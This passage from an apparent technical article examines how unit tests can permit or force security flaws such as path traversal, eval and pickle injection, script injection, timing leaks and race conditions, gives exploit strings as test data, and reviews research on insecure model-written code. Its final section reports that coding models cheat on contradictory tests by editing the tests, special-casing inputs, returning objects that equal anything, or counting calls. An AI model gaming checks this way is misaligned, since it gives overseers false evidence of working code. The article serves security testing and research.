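`process_time` adds up CPU time across all cores, so spreading the work over several of them doesn't help. The test allows 10 milliseconds (ms) per hash. If each hash at cost 12 takes 250 ms on this machine, the function needs 25 seconds and fails.

Cutting the time to 10 ms lets an attacker guess 25 times faster. One such core would take about 29 days to try ten million likely passwords against one account at 250 ms per guess, but only 28 hours at 10 ms. The loss is a little larger with bcrypt, because each step in its work factor doubles or halves the time. Lowering the work factor by four steps leaves 15.6 ms, which is still too slow, so the developer has to lower it by five, which makes guessing 32 times faster.

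Argon2id doesn't get around the limit. *Choosing Parameters*, the guide to the Python library argon2-cffi, puts a hash with the default settings at about 50 ms, so 100 hashes take about five seconds. The guide adds that even one second per guess won't protect a password that appears on published lists of the 10,000 most common ones. At that rate, an attacker could try every password on such a list in under three hours.

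In practice, the time limit forces a weak hash, but a contrived function could hash strings of 16 hexadecimal characters quickly, since the test uses no others, and take the full 250 ms on everything else.

### How hardware and settings change the result

PHP's *Increasing the default BCrypt cost* (2023), a proposal to change the programming language's default setting, gives the time for exactly 100 bcrypt hashes on five processors, in seconds:

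| Processor | Cost 8 | Cost 10 | Cost 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel i5-2430M (laptop, 2011) | 2.12 | 8.06 | 32.8 |
| Intel Xeon E31245 (server, 2011) | 1.64 | 6.40 | 25.6 |
| AMD EPYC 7002 (cloud server, 2019) | 1.46 | 5.86 | 24.4 |
| Apple M1 Pro (laptop, 2021) | 1.52 | 6.10 | 24.0 |
| Intel Xeon E-2246G (server, 2019) | 1.01 | 3.97 | 15.9 |

At cost 8, all five machines exceed a one-second limit, the fastest by about a hundredth of a second. Cost 7 would take half as long, which would bring every machine except the 2011 laptop under the limit. With a 30-second limit, cost 12 would pass on the same four machines but not on the laptop. The same test can therefore force a weaker hash on one machine and not on another, and a harmless limit can become harmful when a project moves its tests to slower machines.

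A site that has to check 100 passwords a second should buy more processors; at 250 ms per check, 25 cores are enough. According to the PHP proposal, busy sites might need extra servers. The project's developers still voted 25 to 0 to raise the default, which had been 10 for 11 years, and chose 12 over 11 by 14 votes to 12. PHP.Watch's *PHP 8.4* confirms that the new default arrived in version 8.4.

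If `hash_password` reads its bcrypt cost from a configuration file, the tests can use a lower cost than the live site. With the test configuration set to 4, the lowest value bcrypt allows, 100 hashes take about a tenth of a second on the processors in the table. A secure program then passes `test_speed`, and the live site keeps its cost of 12.

Developers often lower the cost setting for password hashing in tests, because test suites create many users and hash a password for each. According to Laravel News, the PHP framework Laravel comes with a test configuration that sets the cost to 4. The documentation of AshAuthentication, a login library for the language Elixir, suggests a similar setting, under a comment warning against using the value in production.

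After WordPress switched to bcrypt in version 6.8, desrosj reported in *Improve performance of bcrypt related unit tests* that test jobs were exceeding a 20-minute timeout meant to stop runaway jobs. On PHP 8.4, the usual running time had risen from 7 or 8 minutes to 14 or 15 because the tests created more than 1,240 users. The developers first raised the timeout to 30 minutes, then later let more tests share users and lowered bcrypt's work factor to 5 in the tests only. In the forum thread *Test time doubled after Django 3.2->4.2 and Postgres 10->13 update*, a developer describes test runs that grew from 95 minutes to more than two hours as Django made its default hash slower with each release. That team also used a faster hash in its tests and kept the default on the live site.

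Django's developers have argued about how far to support fast password hashers in tests. Meyer, in *Document that setting PASSWORD_HASHERS for tests can make them much faster*, asked them to describe the setting in the documentation, and they did. Tamlyn, in *Change the password hashers when testing*, then proposed making a fast hasher automatic, because unsalted MD5 had made his test suites six times faster. Another developer worried that differences between the test and live environments would cause surprises. The project eventually declined to add a setting that would save developers one line of configuration.

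Some software has the switch in the program itself. Clearance, a login library for the language Ruby, uses the minimum hashing cost when it detects a test environment. *Reduced number of hashing rounds during tests* (Lockyer, 2022) made a similar change to the publishing platform Ghost, cutting the time per hash from about 140 ms to 3 ms. This is safer than a login bypass behind the same condition, but a failure can be harder to notice. If an administrator mistakenly configures a live server as a test machine, every login still works while the site stores weak hashes.

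bcrypt writes its cost into each hash, which begins with `$2b$12$` at cost 12, so a test can check it:

```python
def test_cost(self):
    cost = int(hash_password("blue teapot").split("$")[2])
    self.assertGreaterEqual(cost, 12)
```

This test has to run with the live site's configuration, and it still passes when somebody raises the cost. A team that also wants quick logins can allow one second per hash. The PHP proposal attributes this rule of thumb to OWASP, a foundation that publishes security advice. Even the slowest processor in the table needs a third of a second at cost 12. Argon2id also includes its settings in the hash. The blog post *password hashing* lists 19 MiB of memory and two passes as one of OWASP's recommendations for it.

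### Files outside the folder

A test of how a program handles input can look alarming and still be harmless. It forces a flaw if the expected result is itself a breach, but not if a program with sensible restrictions could produce the same result. The following function gives visitors the files in one folder:

```python
def read_file(folder, name):
    path = (folder / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(folder.resolve()):
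        raise PermissionError(name)
    return path.read_text()
```

In a path, `..` means the folder above. Without the check, a visitor could enter `../secret.txt` and read a file outside the folder, which is path traversal, CWE-22. This test requires it:

```python
def test_read(self):
    public = self.root / "public"
    public.mkdir()
    content = secrets.token_hex(16)
    (self.root / "secret.txt").write_text(content)
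    self.assertEqual(read_file(public, "../secret.txt"), content)
```

The content is random, so a program can return it only by reading the private file. If the file always contained `hello`, a contrived program could return `hello` without opening anything. Making an exception for this one name doesn't remove the flaw, because any visitor can type the name too. Any program that passes the test therefore has the flaw.

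Now suppose the test asks for `../public/notes.txt`. This name also starts with `..`, but it leads back into the folder. A program that rejects every `..` fails, and its developer may react by deleting the check. `read_file` passes as it stands, because it works out where the path ends before it decides. A safe test can include both kinds of name:

```python
    (public / "notes.txt").write_text("hello")
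    self.assertEqual(read_file(public, "../public/notes.txt"), "hello")
    for name in ["../secret.txt", "../public-old/notes.txt"]:
        with self.assertRaises(PermissionError):
            read_file(public, name)
```

The name with `public-old` catches programs that compare paths as plain text and accept anything that begins like the path of `public`.

### Formulas

A budgeting site may let visitors type formulas. The shortest way to calculate them is Python's `eval`, which runs any Python expression, including one that deletes files. The weakness is CWE-95, eval injection. A test that expects `calculate("2 + 3 * 4")` to return 14 tempts a developer to use `eval` but doesn't require it:

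```python
OPS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
       ast.Mult: operator.mul}

def calculate(text):
    def value(node):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) is int:
            return node.value
        if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPS:
            return OPS[type(node.op)](value(node.left), value(node.right))
        raise ValueError(text)
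    return value(ast.parse(text, mode="eval").body)
```

`ast.parse` breaks the formula into its parts without running it, and `value` then accepts only whole numbers and three operations. If a test also needs `max(2, 3)`, the developer can add that function to the permitted list. Even a test with arbitrary Python calculations leaves a way out, since the program can run them in an isolated process that has no access to files, secrets or the network. The next test expects something that isolation would withhold:

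```python
def test_formula(self):
    key = secrets.token_hex(16)
    with patch.dict("os.environ", API_KEY=key):
        self.assertEqual(
            calculate("__import__('os').environ['API_KEY']"), key)
```

Any program that passes the test must give a secret key to whoever types this formula. In practice the test also forces the program to use `eval`, although a program could pass without it by recognising this one formula and refusing all other code.

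A safer test pairs an ordinary formula with some that the function must refuse:

```python
    self.assertEqual(calculate("2 + 3 * 4"), 14)
    for bad in ["__import__('os').getcwd()", "().__class__"]:
        with self.assertRaises(ValueError):
            calculate(bad)
```

The last formula is for programs that call `eval` but hide Python's built-in functions from it. Attackers can get around this protection by starting from the class of a harmless object, such as the empty tuple `()`.

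### Stored objects

Deserialisation turns stored bytes back into objects. Python's `pickle` format can store almost any object, partly because the data may name a function for Python to call during loading. If a program loads a pickle from a stranger, the stranger can run code on its machine (CWE-502, deserialisation of untrusted data). Yet a test can use the format without requiring the flaw:

```python
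def test_load(self):
    data = pickle.dumps({"theme": "dark"})
    self.assertEqual(load_settings(data), {"theme": "dark"})
```

The natural solution is `pickle.loads(data)`, but dictionaries, text and numbers don't need any function calls, so a loader that refuses all of them passes too:

```python
class PlainUnpickler(pickle.Unpickler):
    def find_class(self, module, name):
        raise pickle.UnpicklingError(name)

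def load_settings(data):
    return PlainUnpickler(io.BytesIO(data)).load()
```

If the settings contained a date, `find_class` could permit that one class. No such list helps when the test expects the data to act:

```python
class MakeFolder:
    def __init__(self, path):
        self.path = path

    def __reduce__(self):            # what to call during loading
        return os.mkdir, (self.path,)

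def test_load(self):
    path = self.root / "new"
    load_settings(pickle.dumps(MakeFolder(str(path))))
    self.assertTrue(path.exists())
```

A program that passes the tests lets whoever supplies the settings create folders on the server. In practice, it will use `pickle.loads`, which also lets them run arbitrary code.

The site usually writes its own settings files, so a test can save and reload them and leave the format open:

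```python
    settings = {"theme": "dark"}
    self.assertEqual(load_settings(save_settings(settings)), settings)
    with self.assertRaises(Exception):
        load_settings(pickle.dumps(MakeFolder(str(path))))
    self.assertFalse(path.exists())
```

A program that stores the settings as JSON, a text format without function calls, passes this test but would have failed the first one. The last assertion fails if the loader creates the folder before reporting an error.

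### Markup

The earlier test of `show` required the function to return a harmless script unescaped, and a program could pass by making an exception for that script. The exception is no longer harmless if the script does damage:

```python
script = "<script>location='/logout'</script>"
self.assertIn(script, show(script))
```

Any visitor who posts this comment logs out everyone who reads it, so even a program that lets through only this string has the flaw. A browser rule that blocks scripts inside pages could still protect readers, but `show` itself can't be secure.

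Many sites want some formatting, and a test may expect `show("<b>hello</b>")` to return `<p><b>hello</b></p>`. The version that escapes everything fails. Deleting the call to `html.escape` makes the test pass and opens the page to scripts, but the developer can instead escape everything and then restore the permitted tags:

```python
def show(text):
    text = html.escape(text)
    for tag in ["<b>", "</b>"]:
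        text = text.replace(html.escape(tag), tag)
    return "<p>" + text + "</p>"
```

A test for this feature should also try a bold tag that carries code, because a careless filter may check only the tag's name:

```python
self.assertEqual(show("<b>hello</b>"), "<p><b>hello</b></p>")
self.assertNotIn("<script", show(script))
self.assertNotIn("<b onclick", show('<b onclick="go()">hello</b>'))
```

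### Security tests that reward unsafe code

Language models can also write tests that require a flaw, even when the purpose of the test is security. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, found several in an experiment with SecGent, their system for writing secure code. They ran it on CWEval, a collection of 119 small programming tasks with tests for both function and security. For each task, SecGent works as follows:

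1. It selects the five CWE entries that seem most relevant to the task.
2. A model writes one functional test and one security test before any program exists.
3. The model writes the program from the task and the CWE entries, without seeing the tests.
4. If the program fails a test, the model gets the error message and may attempt up to two repairs. SecGent keeps a repair only if it passes a test that failed before and still passes any that already passed.

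CWEval's own tests are used only to evaluate the programs, not to repair them. Four open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each wrote five programs per task, and SecGent kept 291 repairs to these programs. According to CWEval's tests, 71 of the repairs made a program both correct and secure when it had not been both before. Another 11 were regressions, in which a program that had been both correct and secure no longer was.

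Ten of the 11 regressions came from the open-weight models, and in five of those ten the generated security test had rewarded unsafe behaviour. One such test expected ten bytes of content from a five-byte buffer, a piece of memory with room for only five. In a language like C, the obvious way to supply ten is to read past the end of the buffer into whatever comes next, which may be somebody else's data. A test of the same feature should expect only the bytes that exist:

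```python
self.assertEqual(first_bytes(b"hello", 10), b"hello")
```

The other five regressions made programs less useful. In three, the functional test was wrong. One test required a directory listing to include the directory's own name, which `ls -l` doesn't print, and the repaired program made up an entry for it. In the remaining two, the functional test was too narrow. It used only the value `en-US` for a web header, so it didn't catch repairs that rejected every value with a space, such as `gzip, deflate`.

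Harmful security assertions led to only about 2% of the 239 repairs that SecGent kept from the open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had no regression of this kind, but at the same rate only about one would be expected among its 52 kept repairs, so this is weak evidence that stronger models avoid the mistake. There may also have been more bad assertions, since the count includes only those that led to a kept repair and a failure on CWEval. On balance the repairs helped, raising the share of programs that were both correct and secure by 2.6% on average for the open-weight models and by 3.0% for Claude, relative to the same programs without repairs.

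One model in the study also made the opposite mistake, adding unnecessary restrictions. With a different prompting method, it wrote five programs for the directory-listing task. One rejected every absolute path (a path that starts at the top of the file system), and others refused to leave the current folder, although the task allowed any directory. All five passed CWEval's security test, but only one passed the functional test. Accessing a path outside the current folder is a breach only if the task forbids it, so the safe test of `read_file` would be wrong for a directory-listing program.

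For another task, SecGent wrote a pair of tests that avoided both mistakes. The program had to redirect visitors only within `example.com`. The security test required it to refuse `example.com.attacker.com`, which belongs to someone else, and the functional test required it to accept `music.example.com`. The first program refused both addresses. SecGent would have kept it without the functional test, but it failed that test and was repaired. The repaired program passed both tests, and CWEval's tests confirmed the result.

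## Vulnerabilities that unit tests cannot easily force

Most of the harmful tests so far required a result that no ordinary secure program would produce, such as the content of a private file. Many vulnerabilities instead cause harm on untested inputs or on a live server that the tests don't use, so a secure program can pass the same tests.

### When a test forces a flaw strictly

Suppose a test calls a function with a fixed list of inputs, and a vulnerable program passes. Anyone who also has a secure program can combine the two:

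```python
def combined(x):
    if x in TEST_INPUTS:
        return vulnerable(x)
    return secure(x)
```

`combined` passes because it returns the vulnerable program's answer to every test input. On all other inputs it is as safe as the secure program, so it can be insecure only if its answers to the test inputs do harm. A test with fixed inputs and repeatable results therefore strictly forces a flaw only if every program that passes violates security during the test.

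This is why the master password test strictly forced its flaw, while the tests with the pinned MD5 digest and the harmless script forced theirs only in practice.

The argument doesn't cover tests with random inputs, such as the earlier test with 100 random passwords. It also doesn't cover leaks that appear only when somebody compares two answers, because it applies to each answer separately.

### Leaks that take two runs to see

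Computer scientists call a requirement a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point in a single run and nothing afterwards can undo it. "Never return a file from outside the folder" is a safety property. If the program returns such a file, the run up to that point is enough to prove the violation, and a test can contain that run.

The function below breaks a different sort of requirement, that a login page should not reveal who has an account:

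```python
def reply(users, name, password):
    if name not in users:
        return "No such user"
    if not verify_password(password, users[name]):
        return "Wrong password"
    return "Welcome"
```

If a login page gives different errors for an unknown username and a wrong password, an attacker can try a list of names and learn which of them belong to customers (CWE-204, observable response discrepancy). The leak comes from the difference between the two messages, not from either one alone. A site that answered every failed login with "No such user" would confuse its customers but would not reveal which names have accounts.

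Clarkson and Schneider (2010), in *Hyperproperties*, gave such requirements their name. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a program satisfies it if each of its runs belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of *sets* of runs, and a program satisfies it if all its runs, taken together, form one of those sets. For the login page, the requirement is

reply(*U*₁, *n*, *w*) = reply(*U*₂, *n*, *w*)

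for every name *n*, all lists of accounts *U*₁ and *U*₂, and every password *w* that opens no account in either. Two runs are enough to refute it. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement that *k* finite runs can refute a *k*-safety hyperproperty, and show that one can check it by treating *k* copies of the program as a single program. A unit test does much the same when it calls a function twice:

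```python
def test_reply(self):
    name, other = secrets.token_hex(8), secrets.token_hex(8)
    stored = hash_password("blue teapot")
    self.assertEqual(reply({name: stored}, name, "wrong"),
                     reply({other: stored}, name, "wrong"))
```

The function above fails. One that answers "Wrong name or password" in both cases passes.

A test can also demand the leak, and a developer who likes helpful error messages may write one in good faith. If it expects "Wrong password" for Anna, who has an account, and "No such user" for Zoe, who doesn't, the natural program leaks. A contrived program could always give Anna and Zoe those answers, whether or not they have accounts, and give everyone else a neutral one. The following lines, in place of the assertion above, rule that out:

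```python
    for _ in range(20):
        owner = secrets.choice([name, other])
        expected = "Wrong password" if owner == name else "No such user"
        self.assertEqual(reply({owner: stored}, name, "wrong"), expected)
```

In each round, a coin toss decides whether `name` has an account. A program whose answer doesn't depend on the accounts can only guess, and has a 2⁻²⁰ chance (about one in a million) of being right in all 20 rounds. Apart from that chance, the test strictly forces the leak.

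Tests cannot check some hyperproperties. For example, no finite number of runs can refute a limit on the *average* response time over all possible runs, because enough fast runs could still bring the average down.

### Missing checks on untested inputs

A website records failed logins with this function:

```python
def log_line(name):
    return "failed login: " + name

self.assertEqual(log_line("anna"), "failed login: anna")
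```

In log injection (CWE-117), a visitor can, for example, enter a name that contains a line break followed by `successful login: admin`, and the log then shows a login that never happened. A unit test whose inputs contain no line breaks can permit this flaw but cannot require it, because a function that removes line breaks also passes.

To force the flaw, the test has to contain the attack, for instance by expecting the forged line in the log. That would look odd to a reviewer, and turning it around gives a good security test:

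```python
self.assertNotIn("\n", log_line("x\nsuccessful login: admin"))
```

Missing checks are common in generated code. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) found that log injection remains a problem in most of the 32 models they tested, as does HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), in which line breaks reach the header of a web server's reply. Of the 170 insecure repairs by AI agents that Bai and colleagues confirmed, 48.2% left out a necessary protection, 21.2% had an inadequate one, and 30.6% introduced a new flaw. The true share of omissions may be higher, because the researchers found candidates partly by searching for dangerous calls, and a missing check often involves no such call.

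### Race conditions

In a race condition (CWE-362), the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations gets ahead. Here a cash machine pays out when the function returns `True`:

```python
def withdraw(account, amount):
    if account.balance() < amount:
        return False
    account.subtract(amount)
    return True
```

Two people can each withdraw 100 from an account that holds 100 if both withdrawals read the balance before either subtracts from it. A test that starts two withdrawals without controlling their timing will rarely trigger this. If the gap between reading and subtracting lasts a microsecond and the other withdrawal comes at a random moment within the same millisecond, they collide once or twice in 1,000 runs. A test that requires both withdrawals to succeed would fail almost every time, even on the vulnerable function, and developers would soon notice.

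The test gains control if it supplies an account that makes each withdrawal wait for the other:

```python
class SlowAccount:
    def __init__(self):
        self.money = 100
        self.both_read = threading.Barrier(2)

    def balance(self):
        seen = self.money
        self.both_read.wait(timeout=5)     # until both have read
        return seen

    def subtract(self, amount):
        self.money -= amount

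def test_parallel(self):
    account = SlowAccount()
    with ThreadPoolExecutor() as pool:
        results = list(pool.map(withdraw, [account] * 2, [100] * 2))
    self.assertEqual(results, [True, True])
```

Now the vulnerable function passes every time. A secure function holds a lock that keeps the second withdrawal from starting until the first has finished. The first withdrawal is left waiting for the second, and the test fails after five seconds. Any program that passes pays out 200 from an account with 100, so the test strictly forces the flaw. A program that never checks the balance also passes, because the test requires an overdraft but not a particular cause.

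For a safe test, one can replace the line with the barrier by `time.sleep(0.1)` and expect exactly one success:

```python
    self.assertEqual(results.count(True), 1)
```

The pause is long enough for the second withdrawal to read the old balance if nothing prevents it, so the vulnerable function almost always fails.

### Memory errors

Languages such as C let a program read past the end of a list (CWE-125, out-of-bounds read):

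```c
int get(const int *list, int length, int i) {
    return list[i];            /* no check that i < length */
}
```

The C standard doesn't define what such a read returns. Suppose a test expects `get(list, 5, 7)` to return 0 for a list of five numbers. The function above passes if the memory past the end of the list happens to contain 0, and may fail with another compiler. A function that checks the position and returns 0 when it is invalid passes with any compiler, so the test favours the secure program.

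*CWEval* (Peng, Cui et al., 2025) detects memory errors more reliably by compiling the program with AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to memory accesses and stops the program with a report when one goes out of bounds. A test could require such a report, and the natural way to pass would be to write code that contains the flaw. A contrived program could instead print a fake report and stop, so even this test would force the flaw only in practice.

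### Differences in running time

The `log_in` function from the earlier login tests lets an attacker find out who has an account by timing its replies (CWE-208, observable timing discrepancy). It rejects an unknown name immediately, but for a known name it first computes a slow hash, which took 250 ms in the bcrypt example.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, describe a case from SusVibes, their collection of programming tasks for AI agents. An agent had to write Django's function for checking a password against a stored hash. Its code passed the functional tests, but returned immediately if an account had no usable password. Login attempts with an unknown username took longer, so a fast reply revealed that the account existed.

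The usual remedy is to check a dummy hash when the name is unknown:

```python
DUMMY = hash_password(secrets.token_hex(16))

def log_in(users, name, password):
    correct = verify_password(password, users.get(name, DUMMY))
    return correct and name in users
```

A test doesn't need a clock for this. If the function is in a file called `login.py`, a mock can count the hash checks:

```python
@patch("login.verify_password", return_value=False)
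def test_unknown_name(self, verify):
    log_in({}, "zoe", "wrong")
    verify.assert_called_once()
```

If the test ended with `verify.assert_not_called()`, it would practically force the timing leak. A program could still pass without the leak by wasting the same amount of time on something else, but such a program would be contrived. The assertion might look sensible because skipping `verify` saves computing time.

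Much smaller differences escape both tests. A program that compares a secret token character by character and stops at the first wrong one takes slightly longer the more characters are right. If single measurements scatter by σ and the true difference is δ, the difference between two averages of *n* measurements each has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). For δ to be at least three times that error, one needs

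*n* ≥ 18(σ/δ)².

Detecting a difference of 10 nanoseconds with a scatter of 10 microseconds requires 18 million measurements of each case, which takes about six minutes if one measurement takes 10 microseconds. An attacker may be willing to wait that long, but few developers would accept such a test after every change. With far fewer measurements, a test that required the timing difference would pass a secure program about half the time.

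### Hidden triggers, design and deployment

Tests cannot require a backdoor unless they contain or compute its trigger. They are also very unlikely to detect one, because a million random inputs would include a random 128-bit trigger with probability 3 × 10⁻³³.

Design flaws often involve more than the function under test. If a test makes 1,000 wrong guesses and then expects the right password to work, `log_in` can't lock the account after those guesses, but a server in front of it can still slow down anyone who guesses too often. A test of the whole site could force the flaw if someone has decided how many guesses are too many. Such limits are often missing. In Rahman and colleagues' benchmark, 98% of the tasks on CWE-770 (allocation of resources without limits) test for a limit that the task description doesn't mention.

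Unit tests have even less control over how a program is deployed. A database may accept connections from the whole internet, or an operator may leave debugging on, while the tests run on another machine with their own settings. A test can require `DEBUG = True` in a settings file, but whoever installs the program can override it.

### What a test can force at most

The table covers the flaws from the earlier examples and those that are harder to force with tests. Each entry gives the strongest effect that a plausible test can have.

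| Flaw | Strongest effect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Secret file that everyone can read | Strictly forced | The file's final state is the flaw |
| Certificate check switched off | Strictly forced | A mock allows only the unsafe call |
| Master password, missing role check | Strictly forced | The breach happens in the test |
| Path traversal | Strictly forced | Only the private file contains the expected text |
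| Reply that reveals who has an account | Strictly forced | Random accounts prevent special-casing |
| Race condition | Strictly forced | The test controls the order of the steps |
| Weak hash, predictable token | Practically forced | Code can special-case a pinned value |
| SQL injection with a harmless name | Practically forced | Code can special-case one name |
| Password hashing that is too fast | Practically forced | Code can recognise the test's passwords |
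| Use of `eval` or `pickle.loads` | Practically forced | Code can recognise the test's input |
| Out-of-bounds read | Practically forced | Code can imitate the result |
| Large timing leak | Practically forced | Code can waste time elsewhere |
| Tiny timing leak | Only permitted | Noise hides the difference |
| Missing check on an untested input | Only permitted | Adding the check changes no result |
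| Backdoor with an untested trigger | Only permitted | Removing it changes no result |
| Unsafe deployment | Only permitted | The test never sees the live system |

How strongly a test forces a flaw depends on how the test is written. A test that doesn't control the timing only permits the race condition. A test strictly forces SQL injection if the name it passes to the code is itself an attack.

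### Turning a security test around

The examples suggest that any reliable security test can be turned into one that forces a flaw by requiring the opposite result. Let *F* be a task's functional tests and *S* its security test, and let the reversed test pass exactly when *S* fails. Together, *F* and the reversed test force a flaw if every secure program that passes *F* also passes *S*, and at least one program passes *F* but fails *S*. Without the second condition, no program could pass both *F* and the reversed test.

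CWEval shows that the first condition is easy to meet. For each of its tasks, which cover 31 CWE types, Peng and colleagues wrote at least one program that passes the functional tests but fails a security test, and another that passes both. The second program shows that *S* accepts one secure solution, but nobody can check every secure solution. If *S* wrongly rejects another secure program, the reversed test accepts it. Vulnerable programs that *S* wrongly accepts don't matter here, because the reversed test rejects them.

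The reversed test should therefore ask for the breach itself. Take a function that decides whether a site may redirect a visitor to an address:

```python
bad = "https://example.com.attacker.com"
self.assertFalse(allowed(bad))     # security test
self.assertTrue(allowed(bad))      # demands the flaw
```

A program that crashes on this address fails the security test even though it doesn't redirect anyone. So it would pass a reversed test that accepted any failure, but it fails the last line.

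Besides return values, CWEval's security tests check running time, memory accesses and side effects such as changed data. Reversing a time check can force a flaw strictly. *SECODEPLT* (2024), a larger benchmark with 44 types of weakness, includes a task based on a vulnerability in the Python library sqlparse. The program has to split text such as `some_text(other_text)` with a regular expression, a search pattern. The vulnerable pattern handles normal text, but for each opening parenthesis it searches the rest of the text for a closing one. The security test supplies some 165,000 opening parentheses with no closing one after them, which takes billions of steps, and the program runs out of time. A reversed test would require the function to take more than ten seconds:

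```python
start = time.monotonic()
match_strings(attack)
self.assertGreater(time.monotonic() - start, 10)
```

A program can pass the test by sleeping instead of searching, but any visitor who sends the same text can still make it stall for ten seconds.

The recipe fails when the test is unreliable. If *S* rejects a secure program in 1% of runs, the reversed test accepts it in 1% of runs, so the secure program has a 63% chance of passing the reversed test at least once in 100 runs.

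Some flaws are easy to force with a unit test even though they are hard to detect by running the program. For certain weaknesses, *SECODEPLT* uses rules that inspect the source code, and it gives CWE-338, weak random numbers, as an example. A single token from a weak generator looks as random as one from a strong generator, but the earlier test with `random.seed(0)` forced the weak generator in practice by requiring its exact first output. A test can also reverse a source-code rule so that it requires the flaw, although a comment containing the right word may then be enough to pass.

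So the recipe works for flaws that a repeatable run can expose, as long as the test accepts every secure solution. Tests can force other flaws too, because a test that checks for one exact value can require a weak method whose output looks normal.

### How often tests merely permit a flaw

In CWEval, SECODEPLT and SusVibes, a secure reference solution and a vulnerable one both pass the functional tests of each task, so the tests allow the flaw but don't require it. The table gives the share of working programs written by models that failed a security test.

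| Source | Model | Tasks | Insecure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4o | 119 | 38% |
| Peng and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 119 | 40% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 11 open-weight models | 899 | 24–60% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 80 | 6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent | 200 | 83% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro with OpenHands | 200 | 83% |

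Even with many attempts, a model may not produce a program that is both working and secure. Peng and colleagues generated 100 programs per task and estimated how often at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If *c* of *n* programs succeed, the estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*. With 50 attempts, GPT-4o produced a working program for 93% of the tasks, but a program that was also secure for only 71%.

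Rahman and colleagues see the same pattern on a larger scale in SPLASH. They took 819 of their 899 tasks from SECODEPLT and 64 from CWEval, and wrote the other 16 themselves. Of 38,774 working programs, 14,495 were insecure. For 86% of the insecure programs, every other working program that the same model wrote for the same task at the same randomness setting was also insecure. The task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, and the model explained only 6%.

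SPLASH picks the safest of several programs, so it can't help when all of them are insecure. A second model reads each finished program under two instructions, one to review its security and one to review its style. SPLASH then looks for code that the model would be less likely to reproduce under the security instruction than under the style one. When a set of six included both secure and insecure working programs, SPLASH picked a secure one 74% of the time, compared with 54% for a random choice.

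The tasks in SusVibes are much larger. Zhao and colleagues start from a change in which a public project's developers fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it. They go back to the version before the fix, delete the whole feature and ask an agent to write it again. The older tests check function, and the tests added with the fix check security. They keep a task only if the old vulnerable code passes the functional tests and fails the security tests, while the fixed code passes both. The 200 tasks come from 108 projects, cover 77 CWE types and need 172 lines of code on average. A task averages about 69 functional tests and fewer than four security tests, so even a large functional suite can miss a vulnerability.

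SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet solved 61% of the tasks, but only 10.5% securely, even though its instructions included a general reminder about security. When told which weakness to avoid, it solved 56% of the tasks, and still only 10.5% securely. These rates don't describe ordinary programming, because human developers had already got every one of these tasks wrong. Some security tests may also fit the developers' own fix so closely that they reject a different secure solution.

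The newest results suggest slow progress. Santos de Moura and colleagues collected 100 programs per CWEval task from each of 32 models, 380,800 in all. In each of the seven model families, the newest generation wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did, but it still wrote some code that passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. The newest proprietary models also reintroduced memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided. The researchers advise developers to repeat their security checks whenever they change models.

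## What coding models do with tests that contradict the task

Suppose the description of `save_token` allows only the file's owner to read the token, but the test requires the permission code `0o644`, which lets everyone read it. A coding model that receives both can follow the test, special-case it, edit it, or leave it failing and report the conflict. Researchers have measured how often models do each, though mostly with tests that require wrong answers to harmless problems rather than vulnerabilities.

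### Tasks that only a wrong program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such conflicts from two existing collections of tasks, LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and SWE-bench (real bugs in open-source projects). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 alter each task's tests in two ways. The one-off version changes a single expected value, for example from 4 to 5. The conflicting version keeps the correct assertion and adds another that expects a different result from the same call. No ordinary program can pass it, just as none could pass a test of `save_token` that contained both the `0o644` and the `0o077` line.

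The altered tests are useless if a correct program still passes them. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran them on the reference solution and on the unrepaired code, and discarded them if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because these lack standard solutions. The final set had 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, each in both versions. Even for SWE-bench, the check shows only that one correct program fails, so a few of the later passes may have come from other correct programs.

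The models could read and edit the test files. On LiveCodeBench, they could submit up to ten times and got feedback on the failures. Their instructions told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. Zhong and colleagues therefore count every pass as cheating.

In these October 2025 results, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. The models cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the cheating.

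The transcripts show four ways of passing:

- editing the test,
- special-casing its inputs,
- returning an object that claims to equal whatever the test compares it with,
- counting the calls, so that the same input gives a different result the second time.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of the cases where they passed. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their passes. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote code that treated the test's input as a special case.

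### Instructions, locked tests and a way to stop

The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the small LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting versions, the strict instructions lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, though o3 still cheated in 33% of cases. Under looser instructions, both models cheated more than 85% of the time, even when the instructions asked only for a program that followed the specification and didn't mention passing the tests. The wording mattered less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where loosening the instructions raised GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting version from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

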